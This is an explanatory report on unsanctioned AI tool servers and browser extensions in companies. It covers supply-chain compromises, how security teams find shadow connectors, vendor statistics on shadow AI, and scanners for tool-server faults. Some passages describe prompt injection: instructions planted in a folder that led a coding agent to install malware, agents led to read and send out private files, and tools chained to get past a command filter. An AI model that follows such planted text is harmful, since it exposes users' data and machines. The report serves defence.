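Employees' conversations with AI systems have also become a target. In December 2025, Koi, the company that reported the postmark-mcp package, described data collection by Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension that promised privacy and had about six million Chrome users. According to Koi, the extension began recording both sides of users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other assistants in July 2025, with version 5.5.0. It did this even when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension.

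Koi found the same code in seven other extensions from the publisher, for a total of more than eight million installations. Many of those users may never have opened an AI site in the browser where the extension was installed. Koi sells tools for vetting extensions, so it gains from such findings, but anyone could inspect the published code.

The publisher's privacy policy mentioned that it collected AI conversations and shared data with an affiliated data broker. But people who installed the extension before July 2025 had agreed to different terms, and then received the new version automatically. The extension also carried Google's "Featured" badge, which is supposed to mean that an extension follows good practices.

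Even if the engineer's company reviews the ticket server, limits its token and approves the AI assistant, such an extension can copy the customer data that the assistant displays in the engineer's browser. A record of approved tool servers would not show the leak.

### What the store's controls caught and missed

The Chrome Web Store has four main defences: a signature on each package, a review before publication, the ability to disable installed copies, and settings that let companies choose which extensions staff may use.

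Signing lets a browser check that a package came through the store and that nobody altered it on the way. This protects against tampered downloads, but it did not stop the Cyberhaven attacker, who published through the real developer's account.

Review has kept out an unknown number of bad extensions, and its failures are much easier to see than its successes. Google said in 2024 that fewer than 1% of installations from the store included malware. This is compatible with the study by Hsu, Tran and Fass, because a small share of a very large number of installations can still affect hundreds of millions of users. Google's newer rules also restrict extensions from downloading and running code after the review, but an extension can still download settings that change what its existing code does.

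Remote disabling is the most obvious defence that tool servers lack. Google can switch off a malicious extension on every computer that has it, as it did with The Great Suspender. This works even if the employee never hears of the problem. But it does not recover stolen data, and it can happen only after someone has identified the extension as harmful.

A company's administrator can allow only extensions on an approved list, reject any that request certain permissions, or block extensions' access to specified websites. An approved list would have stopped employees from installing Urban VPN Proxy on managed browsers, unless someone had approved it. But it would have let through the malicious Cyberhaven update at any company that used Cyberhaven, because the extension's identifier had not changed. Blocking extensions' access to sensitive websites is more durable, since the block still applies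 after an approved extension becomes malicious.

### How far the comparison holds

Tool servers share the conditions that made extensions risky. The controls are where the two differ most:

| | Chrome extension | Local tool server | Remote tool server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared permissions | Listed in the package; the browser enforces them | Usually none for the program itself | OAuth scopes, if the server uses OAuth |
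| Separation from the laptop | The browser's sandbox | Usually none | Runs on the operator's machine |
| Control over updates | The store receives each version | Depends on the package source and launcher; dependencies may change separately | The operator can change the code at any time |
| Ability to disable it everywhere | Google | Usually nobody | The operator; sometimes the client's vendor |
| Text that reaches the model | Usually none directly | Tool descriptions and results | Tool descriptions and results |

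Permissions still matter after installation. If an update to an extension needs a permission that triggers a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. The email server on the engineer's laptop had no list of permissions. It could read the mailbox at first and later start reading saved browser data, and MCP would not require it to ask the user again.

The browser's sandbox keeps web code away from the rest of the computer. An extension normally can't open private files on the laptop or start other programs, while a local tool server can usually do both. But the sandbox protects the machine more than the company's data, because an extension with access to every website can read the employee's webmail without leaving the browser.

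A tool server can be safer than a browser extension because its access can be limited to particular actions. Chrome's permissions mostly specify which websites an extension can reach. An extension that can reach an engineer's webmail may be able to read, delete or send messages, because it acts in a browser where the engineer is already signed in. A read-only OAuth token lets a tool server read messages but not delete or send them. The comparison with extensions therefore doesn't justify moving every connector into the browser.

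OSV listed postmark-mcp as malicious nine days after the first bad version, compared with an average of 380 days for malware in the Chrome study. The records therefore don't show that tool repositories always react more slowly than Google, but one well-publicised package is a poor basis for a general comparison. Nobody could disable the copies of postmark-mcp already installed, whereas Google could have disabled an extension.

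Browser extensions have no close equivalent to the effect of a tool description on a model. An extension's store listing is written to persuade a person, who reads it once, if at all. A tool description influences the model, and through shadowing it also affects how the model uses other servers' tools. An administrator can learn a fair amount about extensions by reviewing each one's code and permissions separately, but reviewing tool servers also requires considering which ones an employee will connect together.

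### The malicious Claude Code extension in Cursor

A case from October 2026 concerns Anthropic's Claude Code extension for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI and its own extension marketplace. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) explains that an editor extension, unlike a browser extension, runs with the permissions of the editor and its user. The Claude Code extension comes from a store, as Chrome extensions do, but has roughly the same freedom on the laptop as a local tool server.

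On 29 October, Cursor's marketplace distributed altered copies of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to a supplier, Fireworks, and that Fireworks had exposed. The attacker used the key to copy records of past coding-agent sessions, a few of which contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these credentials to reach other online tools that Cursor used and eventually found a credential for the marketplace's cache, which temporarily stored the files from which the marketplace served extensions.

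The attacker put the altered copies directly into the cache. Anthropic had not published them, and they were never in Open VSX, the public registry from which Cursor takes its extensions. A reviewer could have approved the real extension, checked its publisher and examined the copy in Open VSX without seeing anything wrong. Anyone who compared the file Cursor delivered with the one in Open VSX during those 11 hours would have seen the difference.

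Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, so some users may have received the altered version without doing anything, according to *What the Cursor Claude Code extension backdoor means* (Owen, 2026). Cursor says at most 5,000 users requested the affected files, but it has not said how many machines the attacker entered.

The code tried to set up lasting remote access to the computer. Cursor's *Security notice* says that a bug made one necessary step fail unless the editor was running with administrator rights, which is unusual. The extension still sent details about the machine to the attacker and left other files behind. Removing the extension might not remove those files, so Cursor published separate clean-up tools and advised affected users to replace any credentials the machine could reach.

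Cursor removed the altered version, then took the whole marketplace offline while checking and rebuilding it. It also persuaded the attacker's hosting provider to shut down the server that the malicious code contacted. This response was faster than most in the Chrome study, and a central marketplace made it possible. Central distribution had also allowed one stolen credential to affect everyone who downloaded the extension that day.

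In its first notice, Cursor named only version 2.1.313 and said it had no evidence that others were affected. The November account also names 2.1.312. A security team that searched its laptops on the first day and didn't search again could have missed a compromised machine. Cursor warned affected users and the administrators of company accounts. If an employee had installed Cursor privately and signed in with a personal account, the employer would have had to rely on that employee to pass on the warning.

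## Finding and counting unsanctioned connectors in an organisation

A company can act on a warning like Cursor's only if it knows which employees use the product. Nobody has told the security team about an unsanctioned connector, so the team has to find it from the traces it leaves in files, logs and account records. Each kind of record misses some connectors:

| Trace | What the security team collects | What it reveals | What it misses |
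|---|---|---|---|
| Client configuration files | Tool-server entries from known folders on company laptops | Server names, launch commands or web addresses, and whether a token is in the file | Unfamiliar clients; connectors saved in a cloud account; personal devices |
| Processes and package launches | Logs of programs that start and what started them | Which local servers actually run, and how often | Remote servers; scripts with uninformative names; personal devices |
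| Network connections | Logs of the hostnames that laptops contact | Remote servers and package downloads | Local servers with no outside traffic; connections from a client vendor's cloud; devices off the company network |
| OAuth grants | Lists of the applications that staff have authorised, with their scopes | AI services with access to company accounts, whatever device the employee used | Fixed keys; grants that only another service records; links between vendors |
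| Code repositories | Client settings and lists of software dependencies | Servers that developers build or share, and who added them | Connectors of staff who don't write code; files that nobody uploaded |

### Traces on laptops and networks

Configuration files are usually the easiest place to start. A company's laptop-management software can search the known folders and list each tool-server entry. An entry shows that someone set up a server, but not that anyone still uses it. Some coding tools also keep settings in each project's folder, which a search of the usual places in the home directory could miss. Many of these files contain working tokens, so a team that copies them whole creates a central store of employees' credentials. It is safer to copy only each server's name and its command or address, and to record whether a token is present.

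Process logs show which local servers run. Security software on a laptop can record each program that starts, the command that started it and the program that issued that command. A local tool server appears as a program started by an AI client, often through a launcher whose command includes the package's name. These logs can reveal a server even if its settings file is in an unexpected place. An employee's own script is harder to recognise, because the log may show only that Python ran a file called "orders".

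Palo Alto Networks' *MCP Servers Are the New Unmanaged API. Start Treating Them That Way* (2026) recommends scanning cloud environments for tool-server processes and for the ports that common frameworks use. A port is a numbered address at which a program accepts network connections. Palo Alto Networks sells software that automates this search. The method works better for servers that developers run in the cloud than for one on a support engineer's laptop. Most local servers open no port because they exchange messages directly with the client on the same machine.

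SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* (2026) reports that Reco, which sells software for finding and securing AI agents, analysed 500 tool servers published on npm and found that just over a quarter exposed a network endpoint. A port scan would therefore have missed nearly three-quarters of them.

Network logs can also miss connectors. In the same sample, 27% of the servers could not make outgoing network calls, so they would produce no outside traffic of their own. This figure describes published packages and may not match what employees install.

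Even a server that uses the network can be hard to identify. A log normally shows which hostname a laptop contacted but not the encrypted content, and a local email server contacts the same mail provider as the employee's ordinary mail program. Remote servers that the client reaches from its vendor's cloud don't appear in the log.

### Grants, code repositories and vendors

In Google Workspace or Microsoft 365, an administrator can list the outside applications that staff have authorised and the scopes each one holds. This list is the best record for finding AI services that work directly in a mailbox. It also covers employees who signed up from a phone or a home computer, because the authorisation is tied to the company account.

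The identity provider may have no record of grants to other services, as WorkOS points out, so the security team may have to check the code host, the chat service and the ticket database separately. A service may also list the fixed keys that employees have created, but a key's label is whatever the employee typed, so a key labelled "test" could belong to a connector to an AI agent.

Links between vendors are even harder to find. *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026), a contributed article in The Next Web, describes a marketing manager who switches on an AI feature in software that their employer already pays for. If the vendor then sends data to an AI company, the data moves between those two companies' machines. The employer may learn of it only from the contract, the product's settings or the vendor's list of subcontractors.

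Searching code repositories mainly finds connectors that developers have set up. A project's files may include client settings, and its dependencies may include the MCP software development kits. The repository's history shows who added them, which later helps the team find an owner. Some entries will be left over from experiments that never ran outside one laptop.

Palo Alto Networks also recommends asking the team that runs a company's developer tools which agents are in use or under development. The company could ask every department the same question, and the NCSC's no-blame approach would make honest answers more likely.

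### Searching for the support engineer's connectors

Suppose the support engineer's company collects all five kinds of record. The email server is fairly easy to find, because it has an entry in the assistant's settings file and the assistant starts it as a separate program. The network log may also show the laptop downloading the package, but the server's later connections look like normal mail traffic. The code repositories contain no record of the server, because the engineer never uploaded the settings.

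Most of these searches could miss the hosted ticket server. If the assistant saves remote connectors in the engineer's cloud account and contacts them from the vendor's machines, the laptop has no configuration entry, no extra process and no connection to the server. The security team would have to check the ticket database's list of authorised applications or, if the vendor shows connectors there, the assistant's administration settings. The company has an administrator with access to those settings because it provides this assistant.

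By contrast, an outside service that sorts the engineer's mail would appear in the mail provider's list of access grants, but its only trace on the laptop would be visits to a website.

If the engineer had instead installed the email server on a home computer, no search of company laptops would find it. The mail provider's access log might still show someone reading the mailbox from an unfamiliar address. Palo Alto Networks suggests watching for credentials used at unusual hours or from unusual places, which could reveal such a connector but could also raise a false alarm whenever an employee travels.

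A team can compare two records to estimate roughly how many connectors are missing from both. Suppose configuration files list 60 local servers and process logs list 50, with 40 in both, for a total of 70 different servers. The logs contain 40 of the 60 servers in the files, or two-thirds. If they also contain two-thirds of all local servers, the true total is 50 ÷ ⅔, or 75, so about five remain undiscovered. This works only if a server's appearance in one record doesn't affect its chance of appearing in the other. The estimate also leaves out connectors that neither record could contain, such as the hosted ticket server, so it is better read as a minimum.

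### Reco's count of unsanctioned AI tools

A company can cross-check its own records in this way, but outsiders have to rely on published counts, most of which come from companies that sell discovery software. Reco's *The Data Behind the Agent Governance Gap* (2026) reports 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size firms. It also reports that four in five AI tools operate without IT oversight, although companies had authorised 79% of their online software overall.

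"AI tool" covers much more than tool servers. SC Media reports that the category includes browser extensions as well as MCP servers, and Reco describes its data as covering "AI agents and applications". A grammar-checking extension could count the same as a server with access to a customer database. The headline figures don't separate the two, so readers can't tell from them how many tool servers employees have installed.

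The sample is also unclear. Reco used data collected by its own product, covering more than 260 AI agents and applications, but its summary does not give the number of companies or employees. Muncaster (2026), in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*, writes that the data came from large enterprises and describes the 414 as an estimate for smaller firms. SC Media presents it as an average that Reco found at those firms. If all the data came from large enterprises, Reco would need another method to estimate a rate for small ones, and its summary doesn't describe one.

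Reco drew the data for its 2025 edition from its own customers, according to *New Study Reveals 400+ Days of Hidden AI Tool Usage Across Enterprises* (Bailiff-Gush, 2025). Customers of a discovery company are not a random sample. They may have bought the product because they already suspected a problem, which would raise the count, or they may be more careful than most, which would lower it.

The result also depends on whether the survey counts products or installations. Suppose 40 people at a company of 200 install the same email server, and nobody uses any other unsanctioned tools. Counting products gives one unsanctioned tool, or 5 per 1,000 employees, while counting installations gives 40, or 200 per 1,000. Reco's summary doesn't make clear which method Reco used.

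If Reco counted distinct products, small firms would tend to have higher rates even if their staff behaved the same way as staff at larger firms. At a company of 50 people, 414 per 1,000 employees is about 21 tools. A company of 5,000 would need more than 2,000 distinct products to reach the same rate, which is unlikely because many of its employees would choose the same ones.

The 2025 edition counted people rather than tools, and found that 27% of employees at companies with 11 to 50 workers used unsanctioned AI tools. The difference between 27% and 414 tools per 1,000 employees does not show growth, because one person can use several tools.

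Reco's figures are reasonable evidence that unapproved AI is common among the companies it observed, but they do not support claims like "a company of 1,000 people has 414 unsanctioned tool servers".

### IBM's estimate of the cost

Articles about shadow AI often put its cost at $670,000 per breach. The number comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which studied 600 organisations breached between March 2024 and February 2025. It is the difference between the average breach cost at organisations with a high level of shadow AI ($4.74 million) and at those with little or none ($4.07 million).

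The $670,000 is therefore the gap between two groups of organisations. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), a shorter article about the study, wrongly describes it as an addition to the global average. The full report's global average was $4.44 million, and organisations with a lot of shadow AI paid only about $300,000 more than that. The full report also attributes about $200,000 to shadow AI in a separate analysis of 30 factors that raise or lower costs.

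In September 2026, Adebayo repeated the $670,000 figure, although IBM had released its next edition in July. Summaries of the new edition emphasise a different comparison, the average cost of breaches that involved a shadow AI incident:

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations studied | 600 | 602 |
| Share with a shadow AI incident | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of those breaches | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
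| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Difference | $0.19 million | $0.40 million |

Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the 2026 figures for shadow AI, and IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives the overall average. By this measure, the extra cost roughly doubled in a year. The last row understates the gap between breaches with and without shadow AI, because the overall average includes both. If the 43% is a share of all 602 organisations, the other breaches averaged about $4.69 million, a gap of about $700,000. The similarity to the older $670,000 figure is a coincidence, because the two figures compare different groups.

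These differences don't show that shadow AI caused the extra cost. An organisation that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may also be slow to notice an intruder or may keep its data in more places. In the 2025 edition, breaches involving shadow AI took about a week longer than average to find and contain. IBM considers this a likely reason for the higher cost, but weak security in general could explain both the delay and the cost.

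The rise from 20% to 43% is also hard to interpret. IBM recruits different organisations each year, and all of them have had a breach, so neither figure represents companies in general. The answers also depend on how hard each organisation looked. In 2025, 11% did not know whether they had had a shadow AI incident. Only 37% had AI governance policies, and 34% of that group regularly audited for unsanctioned AI, which is about 13% of organisations overall. Some of the 69% that reported no incident may not have found one. More searching could therefore raise the reported share even if employees' behaviour did not change.

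IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of organisations had a breach that targeted AI models or applications, and that 27% of these cases involved compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins. That is roughly 5% to 6% of all the organisations studied. This is the most relevant finding for connectors, but it includes approved software, so it is not a count of breaches through unsanctioned connectors.

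IBM sells security and AI governance products. The Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, carried out the study, but IBM sponsored it and analysed the results.

### Counts of people and prompts

Other research measures employees' AI use but not their connectors. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a browser-security company, to count prompts and conversations. It found that nearly 20% of employees use AI weekly, and that the most active 5% of users have at least 144 conversations each, while the less active half have 12 or fewer. Heavy chatbot use can be harmless, however, and an employee in the less active half could have an agent with access to the whole customer database.

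Van Acken and colleagues are academic researchers with no discovery product to promote, but their Dutch study predates MCP and measured unofficial software in general. Kraishan counted servers in a public registry, not those that employees have installed. None of these sources reports how many tool servers are in use at a typical company.

A useful count of unsanctioned connectors would need to include the number of companies and employees covered, separate tool servers from OAuth grants and browser extensions, and distinguish products from installations. It would also need to cover a defined period, because a server that someone tried once in January is less of a concern than one that reads the mailbox every day.

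### What to do with a discovered connector

Listing connectors makes a company safer only if someone acts on the list. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of heads of security, found that about 80% of those fully confident they knew where their AI agents were remained highly concerned about excessive access. Okta sells software that controls such access, but the result makes sense because knowing where an agent is does not limit its permissions.

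According to SC Media, Reco recommends starting with tools whose OAuth grants show at least 60 days of activity. These tools are probably part of someone's daily work and have had time to copy a lot of data. But this approach would put a grant from last week near the bottom of the list, even if it covered an entire mailbox. New connectors can be dangerous too, as the postmark-mcp package was malicious two days after its first release. Adebayo suggests starting with agents that can reach customer data, code or live systems, which is a better guide to how much damage a connector could do.

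The next step is to find the owner. The email server's owner is easy to find because its settings are in the engineer's account on the engineer's laptop. A server in the cloud may run under a shared account, or its creator may have left the company. Adebayo warns that such orphaned agents can keep their access after their creator leaves. The repository's history, the name on a grant or the person who pays for the machine may lead to someone who still knows what the agent does.

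The laptop's owner may not know about the program either, because an AI coding agent may have installed it without any employee choosing it. In *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, Markovic (2026) reports that a planted instruction file led OpenAI's Codex to install malware.

The security team should then ask what the connector is for. The engineer has a real need for the email server, and only deleting it leaves that need unmet. The team also has to check separately whether the server itself is safe.

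If the connector shows signs of being malicious, the team should disconnect the laptop and revoke the credentials before holding that conversation. It should also save the configuration, installed code and logs, because deleting the program first would destroy evidence of what it did. If there is no sign of harm, a short delay may be reasonable so that the engineer has a replacement before the old connection stops working.

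Deleting the email server does not cancel its mailbox token, so an administrator or the engineer has to revoke the token at the mail provider. With the hosted ticket server, the company may have to cancel both the client's access to the server and the server's access to the ticket database. With an outside AI service, the administrator revokes the grant and asks the service to delete the data it has copied, because closing the employee's account may not do either of these things.

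SC Media reports that Reco also recommends a "kill switch" for each agent, so that the company can quickly cut off its access during an incident. For most connectors, this could be a written record of which credentials the agent uses and who can revoke them. The switch is worth testing in advance, because revoking a shared credential may also cut off another system that the company needs to keep running.

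In Okta's survey, nearly 24% of French organisations responded to shadow AI only by notifying users and relying on them to follow the policy. A notice may persuade the engineer to stop using the email server, but the token remains valid.

Finally, the company can offer a reviewed replacement, perhaps an email server that it maintains itself, with permission to read messages and prepare drafts but not to send them. The engineer would still have to send each update by hand, which is slower than the original setup but much faster than copying everything. The team should search again a few weeks later, because restoring an old settings file from a backup can bring the first server back.

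### Monitoring and employee privacy

The searches that find the most connectors on a laptop also reveal the most about the person using it. A process log or a list of hostnames can show that someone is looking for another job or reading about an illness. The connectors themselves may also handle personal data. If an employee connects an assistant to data from a health-tracking ring on a computer that holds company files, that connector is unsanctioned, but the employer has no need to see the health data.

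Many countries limit this kind of monitoring by law. In the EU, an employer needs a legal basis for collecting such data, must tell staff about it and may collect only what the purpose requires. German works councils, which represent employees within a company, generally have a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. A search for connectors that ignores these rules could be unlawful even if it finds a dangerous server.

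A security team can reduce the intrusion on employees' privacy by choosing carefully which records it collects. Lists of OAuth grants are a good first step because they cover company accounts and need no software on anyone's device. On laptops, the team can limit its records to tool-server entries and the programs that AI clients start, leaving out prompts and all other programs. It can also set a date for deleting the logs. These limits make some connectors harder to find, such as a server started by an AI client the team doesn't recognise.

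An employer usually cannot search an employee's home computer, and requiring monitoring software on it would reveal how the whole household uses it. The company can instead refuse mailbox access to devices it doesn't manage. This blocks the email server on the engineer's home computer without anyone having to find it, but it also stops employees from reading their work email on their home computers.

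Discovery software is itself a connector with broad access. A product that lists every grant and reads every laptop's settings may hold more sensitive information than any of the tools it finds. Attackers can also take over a security product, as they did when they hijacked Cyberhaven's extension. The company should review discovery software as it would any other supplier's product and limit it to read-only access where possible.

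## Scanning tool servers for faults

After the support engineer's company finds the email server, it must decide whether the server is safe to keep. Few security teams have time to read the code of every server they find, so many use a scanner, a program that examines code or tool descriptions and lists possible problems.

A scan can list capabilities, vulnerabilities and malicious code together, though each needs a different response. The email server's ability to send messages is a capability. An attacker could abuse it, but it is also the reason the engineer installed the server, so the company can restrict what the server reaches. A vulnerability is an accidental mistake that lets an outsider misuse the server, such as code that passes text from an incoming email to the laptop's command line. An update may be enough to fix it. If the server's author deliberately added malicious code,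 as the publisher of postmark-mcp did by adding a hidden recipient to every message, the company should remove the server and revoke its token.

### Counting capabilities

Reco's analysis of 500 tool servers published on npm mostly counts capabilities. SC Media reports that 50% could run shell commands (direct instructions to the operating system), 82% could read or write local files and 73% could make outgoing network calls. File and network access appeared together in 62% of servers, and 40% had all three capabilities. Muncaster gives 62% as the share with all three, but Reco's own summary gives it as the share with both file and network access.

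Reco calls such combinations toxic because an agent that follows planted instructions could read a private file and send it out. That danger is real, but a legitimate backup tool also needs to read files and send them. The 62% figure also doesn't show that developers tend to combine the two capabilities, because about 60% of servers (0.82 × 0.73) would have both by chance if they were unrelated. The counts can help a company decide which servers to isolate from the rest of the laptop, but they don't show how many servers have anything wrong with them.

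Reco found that about one server in eight opened a network endpoint that required no authentication by default. This is closer to a fault than Reco's other findings, because anyone who could reach the endpoint could use its tools.

### How scanners examine a server

Pattern matching is the simplest method. The scanner searches for text or code structures that often accompany a fault, such as a function that runs system commands. This needs little enough computing power to run on thousands of servers, but it often can't establish whether an outsider controls the command.

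MCPInspect, a scanner built by Li and Gao, checks whether the server's link works and whether a stranger could register the account name behind it. It then downloads the code and runs Semgrep, a widely used pattern-matching code scanner, with its standard rules. Next it finds each tool in the code and the functions that tool calls, and checks whether any of Semgrep's findings fall inside them. A dangerous function in an unused script therefore matters less than one that an agent can trigger. MCPInspect also compares the tool descriptions with lists of suspicious words.

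Li and Gao checked 41 of the servers that MCPInspect had flagged and confirmed 37, a precision (the share of findings that are correct) of 90%. They counted a finding as correct if an input to the tool flowed straight into a dangerous function without being checked.

Data-flow analysis, also called taint analysis, automates that test. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a scanner that treats every tool input as untrusted, follows it through the program, and raises an alert if it can reach a dangerous operation without passing a suitable safety check. Suppose a colleague's order-lookup script puts an order number into a database query. If the script first makes sure the input is a number, data-flow analysis can rule out an attack, while a pattern matcher might flag the query anyway.

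In model-based review, a language model assesses the code or descriptions and can detect suspicious instructions in wording that no pattern covers. *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) combines this with methods that need less computation. The software first applies patterns, which takes about two milliseconds, and stops if it finds an obvious attack. A smaller model trained on examples of attacks then scores the remaining text. Finally, a general language model labels the text "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure", and if the label is "unsure", the software uses the smaller model's score. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with a similar title, surveys this and other scanners.

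In Xing and colleagues' tests, 97.7% of the samples the patterns flagged were attacks, but the patterns caught only 38.9% of all attacks. The patterns and the smaller model together classified 95.9% of samples correctly. Adding the general model lowered that score for six of the eight models tested. Llama 2 reduced it to 74.7%, while GPT-4o-mini raised it to 96.0%. Current models may do better than these older ones, but adding one won't necessarily improve a scanner.

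Model-based code review can also produce many false alarms. *Hunt Them All* describes how Oliveira and Fiser, working for Trend Micro, searched about 19,000 repositories with a Gemini-based agent, which reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. When they asked the same model to remove its mistakes, it kept more than 15,000. They gave a random 2,287 of those to an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. People then confirmed 93 of the 438.

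In 56.4% of the 438 findings, the agent ignored the surrounding code. For example, it reported a flaw that would let an attacker write to a database, although the server already let its users write to that database. The researchers had also told the agent not to report missing authentication, but it did in 17% of cases.

### Comparing scanners on the same servers

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner called SCAN-MCP that constrains the model more. It extracts the code behind each tool, uses a model to propose paths from untrusted inputs to dangerous operations, and applies fixed rules to discard proposals that lack support. The researchers ran it and four alternatives on the same 100 servers, and counted a finding as confirmed only if a person reproduced its predicted effect on an isolated virtual machine.

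| Scanner | Main method | Findings | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Rules that match code | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Model-based review | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Language model alone | Model reads the whole repository | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | Extracted code, a model and fixed rules | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| mcp-scanner (Cisco) | Compares code with tool descriptions | 2 | 0 | 0% |

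Semgrep's 19% isn't directly comparable with the 90% for MCPInspect, which relies on Semgrep but also links its findings to tools. Li and Gao judged whole servers and accepted a direct path in the code as proof, while Zha and colleagues judged each finding separately and required the attack to work. Zha and colleagues also counted a finding as unconfirmed when they couldn't set up a service it needed, so their precision figures may be slightly low.

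The Cisco result shows little about how well that scanner detects malicious servers. Zha and colleagues assumed that the servers were honest and looked for accidental faults, so their test didn't measure how many malicious servers any of the scanners would catch. Comparing a tool's behavior with its description is still a sensible way to look for a server like postmark-mcp.

The filters that raised SCAN-MCP's precision also removed real faults. Without them, SCAN-MCP produced 519 findings, of which 168 were real. The filters removed 325 unconfirmed findings and 44 real ones. AI-Infra-Guard, which was less precise, found 43 confirmed faults that SCAN-MCP missed. A company that runs one scanner and finds nothing can't assume that the server has no vulnerabilities.

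Some faults appear only when an agent uses several tools together. A server might have one tool that saves files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones. Each may look acceptable alone, but an agent could use the first to save a forbidden command in a file and the second to run that file. SCAN-MCP found 19 confirmed problems of this type, and in every case the attack failed with the last tool alone. But it examines one server at a time, so it would not cover the engineer's email and ticket servers used together.

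Hao and Tan (2026) found a similar limit in *MCP Pitfall Lab*. Checks on a server's tool definitions and settings could detect four of their six classes of developer mistakes. They needed a record of what the agent did to detect the other two, in which data passes from one tool to another or from an image into a tool call.

### Kraishan's census of the official registry

Kraishan used pattern matching on a much larger scale and then measured how often it was wrong. In August 2026, the official MCP registry listed 21,643 servers. Of these, 17,190 named a usable GitHub address, and Kraishan could fetch code for 14,353, or 66.3% of the registry. Kraishan left the rest out of the percentages, because counting them as clean would have made the registry look safer than the evidence supported.

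The scanner read up to 40 files per repository, skipped tests and demonstrations, and searched for 31 patterns in eight classes. It flagged 2,183 servers (15.2% of all those scanned), of which 1,599 (11.1% of all those scanned) had at least one finding in a class that Kraishan rates as high-severity.

One rater then labelled 294 findings by hand, 42 from each of seven classes, along with 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. The eighth class, tool poisoning, had no findings to label. The rater counted a finding as a false alarm if the code didn't show whether it was correct. Overall, 165 of the 294 findings (56%) were correct. With only one rater, Kraishan could not measure how often a second person would have disagreed.

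Precision varied so much between classes that Kraishan corrected each one separately:

corrected share = observed share × measured precision

For unauthenticated exposure, multiplying 9.57% by 0.71 gives about 6.8% of servers. For command injection, in which outside text can run as a command, multiplying 1.06% by 0.17 gives about 0.18%, and the number of affected servers falls from 152 to about 25.

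| Class | Observed share of servers | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Dependency without a fixed version | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Fetching unchecked web addresses | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad access | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of secrets | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
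| Forwarding a caller's token | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | 0.00% | – | – |

The correction reverses the order of the four classes from command injection to token forwarding. Although the corrected figures suggest that token forwarding is three times as common as command injection, anyone setting priorities from the raw results would put command injection well ahead. A pattern can reliably identify a missing version number because it is visible on a single line, but command injection depends on where the text came from and what the program did to it, which a pattern usually can't show.

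Multiplying by precision removes the expected false alarms but doesn't add faults that the scanner missed, such as the forwarded tokens in two of the 120 unflagged files. The formula also applies the precision of single findings to a count of servers, but if a server has two independent findings with a precision of 17%, there is a 31% chance that at least one is right. Both problems make the corrected shares too low. The correction for command injection is also based on only seven correct findings, and Kraishan gives a 95% interval of 0.09% to 0.32%.

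After correction, about 7.6% of the scanned servers have a high-severity fault, and most of those faults are network exposure. Typically, the server accepts connections from any network, accepts browser requests from any website, or has authentication switched off. Kraishan attributes these faults mostly to insecure defaults in the templates and frameworks that developers use. The engineer's email server runs locally, so it is unlikely to have this problem.

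Old connection methods are a useful warning sign. Of the 308 servers that declared a method MCP has since deprecated, 44.2% had a high-severity finding before correction, compared with 12.3% of those that declared the current remote method and 9.3% of those with no remote version.

### Why the surveys disagree

Published estimates of how many tool servers are faulty differ mainly because researchers counted different things:

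| Study | What it examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers in the official registry | High-severity pattern, corrected for false alarms | About 7.6% of servers |
| Li and Gao | About 31,000 listings in four catalogues | Semgrep finding linked to a tool | 833 servers |
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | Finding from SonarQube, a general code scanner | 7.2% of servers |
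| Oliveira and Fiser | 2,287 findings from about 19,000 repositories | Flaw that people judged exploitable | 93 findings |
| Zha and colleagues | 100 sampled servers | Attack reproduced on a test machine | 124 findings |
| Reco | 500 servers on npm | Ability to run shell commands | 50% of servers |

Li and Gao found 833 vulnerable servers. Among the listings from which MCPInspect could extract tools, the rate is about 2.7%, ranging from 1.2% in one catalogue to 4.4% in another. The 833 servers are 1.2% of all 67,057 collected, but the vulnerability scan, like the check of tool descriptions, covered only four of the six catalogues.

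Kraishan's results are close to those of Hasan and colleagues only by coincidence. Exposed credentials were the most common problem in the SonarQube results, affecting 3.6% of servers, while network exposure made up most of Kraishan's total. Kraishan warns that differences between such surveys may come from the scanners' accuracy as much as from the servers.

Researchers also disagree about what a vulnerability is. Zha and colleagues count a server as vulnerable if its tool runs any shell command it receives, because an attacker who steers the agent could run anything. Reco would count the same tool as having a capability rather than a vulnerability. Oliveira and Fiser generally dismissed a flaw if it gave an attacker nothing beyond what the server already allowed. A server that a developer installs on purpose to run terminal commands could therefore count as vulnerable in one study and normal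 in another.

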